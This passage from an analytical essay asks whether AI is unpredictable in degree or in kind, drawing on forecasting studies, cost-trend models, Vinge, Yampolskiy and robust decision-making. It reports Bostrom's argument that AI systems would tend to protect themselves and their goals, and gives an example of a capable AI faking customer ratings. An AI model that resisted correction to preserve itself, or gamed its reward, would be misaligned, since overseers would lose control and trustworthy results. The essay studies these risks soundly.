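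Mullins's team could not check over 40 percent of the usable forecasts, and those may have differed from the rest. The results also depend heavily on what exactly each forecast predicted. Under the team's rules, a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a prediction that they would be common by then did not.

Muehlhauser commissioned the follow-up for Open Philanthropy but found its results hard to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked for a study without serious flaws that scored a large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found none, so he gives no hit rate of his own.

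Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That was right if wide access means thousands of people, but decades too early if it means billions. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check.

Even clearly worded forecasts have other problems. Most forecasters did not say how confident they were, so a wrong guess made with 55 percent confidence looks as bad as one made with 95 percent. There is also usually no baseline for how difficult a prediction was. Predicting the year of a new invention deserves more credit than predicting that the population will grow, but a simple hit rate counts them equally. Few of the forecasters had reason to think that anyone would check their predictions.

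Because of these faults, neither Kott and Perconti's 76 percent nor the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found shows whether technology is predictable in general.

### Eight predictions about 2020

Elon University and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, repeatedly asked internet experts what digital life would be like in 2020. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the predictions, from surveys held between 2005 and 2011, and asked some of the experts how those predictions had turned out.

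On five of the eight, the majority was between 51 and 57 percent. For example, narrow majorities of experts expected cheap mobile connections almost everywhere and rejected the idea that the internet would make people more tolerant. Both majorities look broadly right. The two large majorities look less accurate. In 2009–10, 81 percent expected the internet to make people more intelligent by 2020, and 72 percent expected it to make governments, companies and other institutions much more efficient and responsive. Research on intelligence has since given mixed results, and Stephen Downes, one of the experts on institutions, was surprised by how slowly they had changed.

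Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future had argued that the internet would sharpen people's minds. In 2020 he said he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion, because he and other futurists had thought of it as a way to find information rather than to interact. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, had predicted in 2007–08 that online life would push people to extremes, but she was still greatly surprised by how far the division had spread offline.

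Vogels and colleagues did not formally score the predictions. The experts chose whether to take part, and a 56 percent vote for a statement is not the same as a 56 percent probability. Several of those interviewed in 2020 had been on the side that turned out right, which may make the group look wiser than it was.

### Recognizing what will matter

Experts can also see an event happen without realizing how important it will become. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that this is unavoidable. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened up to now. Even this chronicler could not say which events future historians will consider important, because their judgment will depend on things that have not happened yet.

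Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested the argument on nearly two million cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09 percent, for the official record of American foreign policy. To estimate what people thought at the time, the researchers scored each cable on 22 markings, such as its secrecy level and whether it was meant for the president. They also trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text, and tried both methods on the 1979 cables.

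| Cables from 1979 | Judged important | Later chosen by historians | Share correct | Chosen cables overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings made at the time | 770 | 17 | 2% | 151 of 168 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 14% | 141 of 168 |

The diplomats' markings did much better than chance. A cable picked at random from 1979 had about a 0.05 percent chance of being one the historians chose, so 2 percent is roughly forty times higher. When the researchers tested the markings on equal numbers of chosen and ordinary cables, they worked well. They did badly on the full set because important cables were so rare that even a small rate of false alarms produced far more false alarms than correct markings.

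The historians later chose one cable that the model had ranked near the bottom, an unclassified message about reviewing a policy against hiring gay people. In 1979 it looked like office administration, but later developments in gay rights made it important.

The official record is an imperfect standard because the historians who compiled it could not have read every cable and would not have printed ten that reported the same events. Risi and colleagues found that 83 of the model's 173 false alarms covered the same subjects as cables the historians had chosen. If all 83 count as correct, 55 percent of the cables the model flagged were correct, but it still missed most of the cables the historians chose.

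These numbers describe diplomatic messages, so they do not apply to technology. But successful inventions are probably also hard to identify in advance because they are rare. A well-informed person in 1979 might have explained why cellular phones mattered more than a new kind of doorbell, yet still have failed to pick them out from thousands of new products.

### Measuring unpredictability

For costs, "more unpredictable" can have an exact meaning. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of canceling out. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

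y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock,

where μ is the trend and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, someone estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it. The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

- **New shocks.** Each future year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add τK².
- **A wrong trend.** An average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster applies it τ times over, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

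The total is

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

For short forecasts, the new shocks matter most. Once τ is larger than m, the error in the trend matters more.

Solar panel costs fell by about 10 percent a year, with K = 0.15. With ten years of past changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/10 = 20. The variance is 0.15² × 20 = 0.45, and its square root is 0.67. An error of 0.67 on a logarithmic scale is a factor of e^0.67, or about 2. The table repeats the calculation for DRAM, a common computer memory chip, and for DNA sequencing. Each starts at a cost of $100, and about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the range.

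| Technology | Trend (μ) | K | Forecast after ten years | Typical error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | $37 | Factor of 2 | $19 to $72 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | $1.11 | Factor of 5.5 | $0.20 to $6.08 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 2 cents | Factor of 41 | 0.05 to 92 cents |

A technology's future price can be very uncertain even when the direction of change is fairly certain. The typical error in forecasting the cost of DNA sequencing is twenty times as large as for solar panels, but a forecaster could be more confident that sequencing would get cheaper. On these figures, the chance that the cost would be no lower after ten years is about 7 percent for solar panels and 1 percent for sequencing.

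Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress alone would make it harder to forecast than solar panels. A short record would make forecasting harder still. In the example, the bracket rises from 20 to 30 with five past changes instead of ten.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested its method by forecasting costs that were already known, using only data from earlier years. It made more than 6,000 such forecasts, covering 53 technologies and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because unusually fast or slow progress tended to persist from one year to the next. Correcting for this raises the typical error for solar panels from a factor of 2 to about 2.6.

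*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this kind of forecast with one based on knowing how much of a product people will make in total. The second is only slightly more accurate, and when one is badly wrong, the other usually is too, in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Early in a technology's life, a forecaster does not know whether it will show clear improvement. The model also covers only costs, so it can't predict how many people will buy solar panels or what cheap electricity will do to a coal town.

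Within those limits, researchers could test AI in the same way by choosing a measure such as the cost of a fixed task, making forecasts from past data, and dividing each error by the size the formula predicts. If AI's errors were large but in line with its K, AI would be less predictable than solar panels in the same sense that DNA sequencing is. If the errors were often far larger than the corrected formula allows, the method would not work for AI. A sudden change of trend, like the shorter doubling time METR reported in 2026, would not by itself show that the method fails, because several of the 53 technologies had such changes too.

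### What a fair test requires

To show that AI is uniquely unpredictable, someone would have to compare forecasts that differ only in the technology.

Covello remembered the phone industry predicting a product feature, whereas Harari was talking about which skills children will need in 2050. Comparing them mostly shows that features are easier to predict than societies. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suggest that many AI forecasts failed because they were about machine intelligence in general, which has no accepted measure. Analysts could check mobile-phone forecasts against subscriber counts.

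In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, which was 29 years too early. In a textbook published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake Kasparov in 1997. The two pairs were forecasting nearly the same event, but Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data and were looking only two years ahead.

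The comparison requires forecasts recorded beforehand, not memories or famous quotations. A good model is the list of dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel that the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks published on 1 January 2018. Some reached to 2050, and he promised to score them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) left the original post unedited, including its typing errors. The older technologies need similar records, and researchers should choose which technologies to include without regard to whether they succeeded. If they include the internet but leave out videotex, they are already using hindsight.

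Nobody has run such a test, but existing records allow a rough version for adoption over a year or less. In 1986, American mobile-phone operators had 14 percent more subscribers after six months than they had forecast. In 2025, forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned that year. AI looks much harder to predict on these numbers. But the comparison is loose because revenue differs from subscribers, the AI forecasts probably looked further ahead, and the phone operators knew their own sales plans. The FCC's 1994 forecast of phone subscribers six years ahead was about as far off as the AI revenue forecast.

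## Whether superintelligence is unpredictable in a different way

None of the four forecasting records covers a machine that could outthink its forecasters at nearly everything. Some writers argue that superintelligence would therefore add a source of forecasting error that can't be found in any past record. This would make AI unpredictable in a different way only if it also caused the forecasting methods that worked for earlier technologies to fail.

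### Vinge's wall

The best-known argument comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create something more intelligent than people. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded". He wrote that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. Vinge could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity.

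Vernor Vinge first met the problem while writing fiction. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, he recalls trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The difficulty is that an author has to think of any brilliant idea he gives a character.

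A government planning for AI may need to know only the eventual outcome, and Vinge was willing to forecast a good deal. He treated the consequences of superintelligence as much harder to predict than its arrival. He extended the steady trend in computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work in the years before it. He also described how the Singularity might never come. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work it needed.

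Other writers thought they could predict some of what would follow the Singularity. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two of them. Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to behave in economically rational ways. He also suggested that the world after the Singularity would reflect the values of the people who built the first superintelligence. Michael Nielsen argued that people could at least rule out anything the laws of physics forbid.

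These replies refute the claim that nobody can know anything, but knowing that people will never travel faster than light does little to help a pension fund plan. Bostrom's suggestion about values would be more useful, though it assumes that builders can give a machine the values they intend.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn Vinge's intuition into a theorem. He argues by contradiction that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its goals.

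1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the first line is false.

The argument works well for a chess opponent, since anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by copying it. But the proof shows only that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, which would be true even if just one decision in a million were unpredictable. A child can predict that a superintelligence answering honestly will say that 7 times 8 is 56, and that it will never lose at tic-tac-toe. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict such a system better than chance.

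The step from predicting decisions to being equally smart is also doubtful. Suppose a woman who can't play chess runs a copy of a chess program, with the same settings and no random choices. She can see the original's next move before it plays, but she still can't play chess. Yampolskiy could answer that the copy made the prediction, and the copy is as good at chess as the original. But then the proof no longer shows that a person with the right equipment can't predict a superintelligence. The practical obstacles are more serious. The copy may need as long as the original to reach a decision, and running a copy of a dangerous system may be as risky as running the original.

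Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. The theorem also applies to ordinary programs such as payroll software, so it can't show that AI is unpredictable in a different way.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* rebuilds the proof without the doubtful step. It argues that an agent can act well in complicated surroundings only if it has a good model of them, and that a more intelligent agent has a better model. An observer has to capture that model to predict the agent's actions, but a less intelligent observer would have to derive it from a less accurate one. The essay considers the objection that the observer might have a simpler or faster method. It replies that intelligent agents are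 also under pressure to be simple and fast, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

This version treats a model's accuracy as a single quantity, but one person can know less than another overall and still know more about a particular subject. An accountant who knows almost no medicine may predict exactly how a surgeon will fill in a tax return.

In both versions, the difficulty grows with the gap in intelligence, and Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to that gap. People already live with such gaps when they see a surgeon or hire a lawyer, so the difference may seem to be one of degree, but no human could check a superintelligence the way a second surgeon can check the first. A dynamo also makes no decisions, so Yampolskiy has found a source of error that earlier technologies lacked. Whether it makes the old forecasting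 methods fail depends on how often a planner needs to know individual decisions.

### Predicting the winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, think individual decisions matter less than they seem to. On the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they imagine playing the chess engine Stockfish 17. They could not predict its moves unless they played at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win.

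Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. When the observation settles the question completely, this comes to

surprise = log₂(1/p) bits,

where p is the probability that the observer had given to what happened. White has 20 legal first moves. An observer with no idea which one Stockfish will play gives each a 5 percent chance, and seeing the move brings her 4.3 bits of surprise. If she gave Stockfish a 99 percent chance of beating her, its victory brings 0.014 bits, about 300 times less.

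This differs from the unpredictability of dice. Arbital describes an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that a human opponent would assign to Deep Blue's moves. On any given turn, she expects the same moves from both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than she realized, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

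In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict a single turn. He only needs to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

Chess suits this argument because skill almost entirely determines who wins. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson point out that much of the world is chaotic, meaning small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Suppose errors double every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would then add only about ten days of useful forecasts, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand, and measuring them a million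 times more precisely would add about twenty. Even a superintelligence would not know the weather far ahead, so nobody could count on it to achieve a goal that required that knowledge.

A commenter on the post replied that intelligence is less about predicting the world than about steering it. A good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it and avoids the chaotic parts of the table. Kaj Sotala adds in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction has limits, but humans are not necessarily close to them. People can therefore expect a superintelligence to succeed where a capable agent can steer the outcome, and to do less well where the outcome depends on chance. Chaos also made the weather hard to predict long before computers existed, so it is not a reason to think AI is unpredictable in a different way.

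### When nobody knows the goal

The chess example depends on knowing the goal, since everyone knows that a chess engine is trying to win. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver is heading can't work out the destination from how well he drives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a system's high intelligence is little guide to its goals.

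Bostrom still sees three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers succeed in giving it a particular goal, people can expect it to pursue that goal. If it is a copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later changes could corrupt them. If neither applies, people can consider what would be useful for almost any goal. A system with a goal for the future is usually more likely to achieve it if the system still exists then and still has that goal, so Bostrom expects a wide range of systems to protect themselves and their goals.

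Arbital gives a similar example. Someone who found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables were meant to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

Such predictions have exceptions. A system whose only goal is to finish a calculation by noon has little reason to protect itself after that. Bostrom himself lists cases in which a system might change its goals, for example to persuade others that it will keep a bargain. The predictions are also vague. Someone who correctly expects a system to gather resources still doesn't know which ones it will take, when, or from whom.

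Knowing the goal approximately may not be enough either. According to the essay that rebuilt Yampolskiy's proof, training can leave a system with a goal that only resembles the intended one, and the mismatch matters more as the system becomes more capable. For example, a delivery company that wants satisfied customers might train an AI to raise its customer ratings. A weak system might do this by delivering parcels on time, while a much stronger one might find it easier to fake the ratings. Someone who assumed that both systems aimed to satisfy customers would be roughly right about what the weak one would do and badly wrong about the strong one.

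This is a better argument for a difference in kind than Yampolskiy's proof, because it casts doubt on predictions of the outcome, which the chess example had suggested were safe. Greater efficiency never made a dynamo better at pursuing the wrong aim. Companies and governments have sometimes become better at doing so when they rewarded staff for hitting a badly chosen target, so the problem has precedents among organizations, if not among machines. Its seriousness depends on how well engineers can learn a system's real goal before they rely on it, and Aguirre doubts that they can do so reliably.

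### Research that speeds itself up

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Vinge, who quotes him, expected each generation of machines to produce the next one faster.

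A simple model shows why this matters for trend extrapolation. Let A be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that

growth of A per year = k × A^p,

where k is a constant and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into research. If p is 1, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. If p is less than 1, its percentage growth slows down, and if p is greater than 1, it speeds up. In the table, A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10 percent a year.

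| Years from the start | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

After two years, the three cases differ by less than most measurements could detect, but after 19 the largest is about a hundred times the smallest. With p at 1.5, A becomes infinite in the twentieth year, which is physically impossible, so the model fails when a forecaster would most want to use it. Kurzweil and Modis had the same trouble with S-curves, because they could not tell from early data how high the ceiling was.

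If p stayed well above 1, AI would be unpredictable in a different way. Farmer and Lafond's method uses past errors to estimate how large future ones will be, and this would no longer work if the trend depended on how capable AI had already become. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing is evidence that the feedback is already strong, but one estimate isn't enough to determine p.

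In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that runaway improvement in AI methods may be possible but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They point out that AI developers already relied heavily on AI without a sudden jump in progress. They also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades because other ideas were popular.

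That evidence comes from human researchers, who compete for jobs and attention. AI systems need not share those incentives, though systems trained on the same papers could be just as conformist.

The feedback itself is not new, since people have long used computers to design better computers, and in 1993 Vinge could already point to software that helped engineers design things. But people remained part of the process and limited its speed. Trends have also changed pace suddenly before, as internet traffic did in the mid-1990s, so a trend that speeds up and then holds steady would differ from past ones only in degree.

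### The pace of human adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument would hold even if AI research sped up without limit. They think better methods change the economy only after companies build products, people change their habits and institutions change their rules. That took decades with electricity, and they expect it to take decades with AI too.

Their first example is a list of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. They found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant that a doctor already suspected an infection.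 The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than twenty years because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headlines about fast adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If adoption stays slow, forecasters will have years to watch a new capability before it changes much, as they did with the electric motor.

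*AI is not normal technology* replies that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about the technology. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is ordinary, but it doesn't help someone forecast what AI will do to hospitals, because that requires predicting the institutions and the technology together. The paper makes a better point about comparisons, noting that smartphones, search engines and social media became widespread within years, and that surveys of adults leave out companies that connect AI directly to their own software. The 2024 figure for working hours is also now more than two years old.

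A deeper objection is that people did all the adapting in the earlier cases. Factory owners took decades to learn to arrange a building around electric motors. An AI that could do the work of engineers and managers might redesign the factory itself, or run a new company that had no old layout to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that some delays come from outside the company. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and societies will not let anyone experiment freely on people to learn faster.

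Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI won't leave people behind, because people will be using it too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. *AI is not normal technology* cites chess as a counterexample. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. The reply gives protein structures as a second counterexample. Predictions had been stuck at about 40 percent accuracy, for reasons other than human slowness, until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

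Adoption could be fast and still predictable. Forecasters of electricity and mobile phones often went wrong because they misjudged what people would want and how soon they would change. If machines made more of the decisions about what to adopt and when, forecasters might be able to predict adoption from the cost of computing more accurately than they have so far.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

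Some philosophers have argued that no society can foresee its own future, whatever technology it has. Karl Popper made the case in *The Poverty of Historicism*, and the blog ayjay reproduces his summary. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. The second premise rests on a point of logic, that anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. Popper believed that he had shown this "for strictly logical reasons", according to the blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*

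Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will soon invent the wheel. His companion asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By the time he has finished, he has invented the wheel himself, so he can no longer predict its invention.

Popper's argument applies to electricity as much as to AI. Anyone who had explained in 1877 why a lamp needed a thin filament with high resistance would have given Edison the main idea of his invention. The exponent of matrix multiplication is a recent case, because nobody could be sure of 9/4 without the proof. Popper argued that calculating machines could not predict their own future results either. If he was right, a superintelligence could not predict its own discoveries.

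But the argument proves less than it seems to, because people can often describe what an invention will do without knowing exactly how it will work, as Crookes did with the wireless telegraph. The argument also doesn't rule out forecasts of tendencies. Mises Wire mentions a defense of Marx, one of Popper's targets, which holds that he described tendencies and never made unconditional predictions. Most modern AI forecasts are even more cautious because they give probabilities.

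AI could speed up discovery. Suppose a ten-year plan can survive about ten major surprises. If one arrives each year, the plan lasts its full term, but if ten arrive each year, it is out of date after one year. The planner knows equally little about the surprises in both cases, but in the second they arrive ten times as fast.

Arbital's contributors, whom Yampolskiy quotes, point out that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, even though both were human. They offer this as a reason to expect surprises from a smarter mind, but it also suggests that such surprises can happen without a smarter mind. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly do not try to forecast beyond a world with advanced but controllable AI, because they think that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial society but not electricity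 or computers.

### Unpredictable, dangerous and irreversible

People who call AI uniquely unpredictable often mean partly that a mistake would be terrible or permanent, but how bad an outcome would be is separate from how hard it is to predict. Next year's bestselling novel is hard to predict, but a wrong guess would do little harm. An engineer may be nearly certain that a cracked dam will burst this winter, which would be disastrous for the town below and impossible to undo. If a new estate doubled the number of houses the flood would destroy, the stakes would double, but the burst would be no harder to predict.

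Yudkowsky and Soares fear superintelligence largely because they think they can predict how a contest with it would end, so it would be good news to them if the future were less predictable than they suppose.

A probability can also be uncertain for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an asteroid with a nuclear war in a passage that *AI is not normal technology* quotes. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Measurement can't settle a 10 percent estimate of nuclear war in the next decade, because the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made. Narayanan and Kapoor liken the risk of catastrophically misaligned AI to the asteroid, since more research might show that the true risk is zero. *AI is not normal technology* likens it to nuclear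 war, because the risk depends on how billions of people and systems will behave.

Both may be right about different parts of the problem. Researchers could learn from experiments whether a particular training method gives a system the intended goal. Who will use the method, and under what pressure, depends on future choices. Only this dependence on future choices resembles what made electricity and the internet hard to foresee.

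### Observations that would favor each view

Some of the disagreement could shrink as evidence comes in.

| What to watch | Favors a difference in degree | Favors a difference in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a fixed measure, such as the cost of a given task | Errors are large but in line with the measure's past ups and downs | Errors increasingly exceed that range as AI does more of the research |
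| The pace of AI progress | It settles at a new steady rate after each increase | It keeps accelerating without more people or money |
| Adoption in cautious fields such as medicine | New systems still take years of trials and retraining | Organizations run by AI replace existing ones within months |
| Predictions of how a system will behave, based on its intended goal | They stay about as accurate as systems become more capable | They get worse as systems become more capable |
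| Teams of people and AI | They keep doing better than AI alone in most work | People add nothing in most work, as in chess |

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at both. An AI that raised a lot of money for charity would not refute the prediction about persuasion, since people often give willingly. An AI that forecast elections far better than the best human teams would refute the prediction about forecasting. It would be evidence that AI can far outperform people outside closed games like chess, but it would also help people predict what was coming.

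## Planning when forecasts are unreliable

Uncertainty about AI is not by itself a reason to hurry or to slow down. A hiker in thick fog should stop if she is near a cliff but keep walking if she would freeze overnight, so the right choice depends on dangers other than the fog. Writers have drawn at least four conclusions from the claim that nobody can foresee AI, and each needs a further premise.

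| Conclusion | Premise it needs besides unpredictability |
|---|---|
| Hold back | Some possible harms are permanent, and holding back is less dangerous than going on |
| Wait for evidence | The evidence will come while there is still time to act on it |
| Keep options open | Options take years to prepare and cost little compared with the danger |
| Go faster | Rivals will not slow down, and speed helps defenders more than attackers |

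Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that threats from which humanity could never recover call for prevention, because nobody could learn from the failure. The case for holding back also needs a separate argument about delay, which can do permanent harm too. For example, a patient might die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find.

Narayanan and Kapoor lean toward waiting for evidence before restricting AI. They agree with Marchant and Stevens, who compared ways of governing new technologies, that precaution suits AI poorly because its risks are hard to establish before people use it. But they want governments to prepare in the meantime.

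*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the think tank LawAI, starts from "profound uncertainty" about what transformative AI will be able to do and concludes that governments cannot wait until it exists to prepare. The paper also assumes that such AI may arrive within ten years, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that the capacity to govern it takes years to build. The conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption, because a government that could hire and train good inspectors in a month would have little reason to start now.

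The belief that AI is different in kind can also lead to haste. *AI is not normal technology* argues from this belief that the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their means of attack. Aguirre draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar belief.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why technologies are hard to control. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

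One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He wrote that we smile at this only with hindsight. Dust was a real nuisance that people could do something about, while nobody could predict the larger effects of cars with enough certainty to justify controls.

Parliament regulated electricity early, and when its 1882 law discouraged some people from starting companies, it eased the terms in 1888. The correction was fairly easy because few people yet depended on the industry. An early warning was not enough to protect privacy on the internet. The Institute for the Future warned in 1982 about the loss of privacy, but advertising based on personal details later came to pay for much of the web.

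Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily reverse once they discover a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For example, a city that closes a street to cars with movable barriers risks less than one that digs up the road. This advice works for only some AI decisions. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website within minutes, but it can't recall a model after the public has downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

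### Choosing a policy without a forecast

Robust decision-making starts with policies, whereas planners usually forecast the future first and then look for the policy that suits it best. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed the method for problems such as climate change and water supply.

1. List some possible policies and the uncertain facts that could affect how they turn out.
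2. Estimate, usually with a computer model, how each policy would do under many combinations of those facts.
3. Find the conditions in which each policy fails badly.
4. Change the policies to repair those failures, and test them again.

The aim is a policy that does tolerably well across many futures, even if some other policy would do better in any given future. The example below uses invented scores from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). "Regret" is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in the same column.

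| Policy | AI progress stalls | Fast progress, repairable harm | Fast progress, permanent harm possible | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Strict limit now | 40 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Build safeguards now, with a limit that starts at a measured capability | 85 | 75 | 60 | 20 |

The third policy comes first in only one column, but it never does terribly. It is also a reasonable choice for people who disagree about the odds. Leave out the middle column, and let p be the probability of the right-hand one. The average scores are then

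- carry on: 100 − 100p
- strict limit: 40 + 40p
- safeguards: 85 − 25p

Building safeguards has the highest average when p is between 20 and about 69 percent, so someone who put the danger at 25 percent would choose the same policy as someone who put it at 65 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object even to such loose probabilities. They think estimates of catastrophe from AI have no basis comparable to a car insurer's accident records or a poker player's calculated odds. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Robust decision-making has much the same goal, and it can avoid probabilities altogether by comparing each policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best option in a given scenario.

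The method requires judgments about the scores. Someone who fears that a strict limit would put a few companies in permanent control of AI would score the limit much lower than 80. The safeguards' score of 60 also assumes that they are ready in time. If they came late and their score fell to 10, their largest regret would be 70, and the strict limit would look better.

### When a safeguard takes two years

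Suppose a safeguard such as a secure data center or a new inspection agency takes 24 months to build. The table shows how far time horizons would grow over that period at the two doubling times METR has reported, starting from the 27 hours it measured in November 2026.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 24 months | About 11-fold | About 100-fold |
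| A 27-hour horizon becomes | About 290 hours | About 2,700 hours |
| The same in full-time human work | 7 weeks | 16 months |

Suppose the safeguard has to be ready when models reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. At the slower rate, models will get there in three years, and the safeguard will be ready a year early. At the faster rate, they will get there in about 19 months, and the safeguard will be five months late. To finish on time at that rate, its builders should have started when the horizon was about 10 hours. If they wait to start until models reach the dangerous level, the safeguard will be two years late at either rate.

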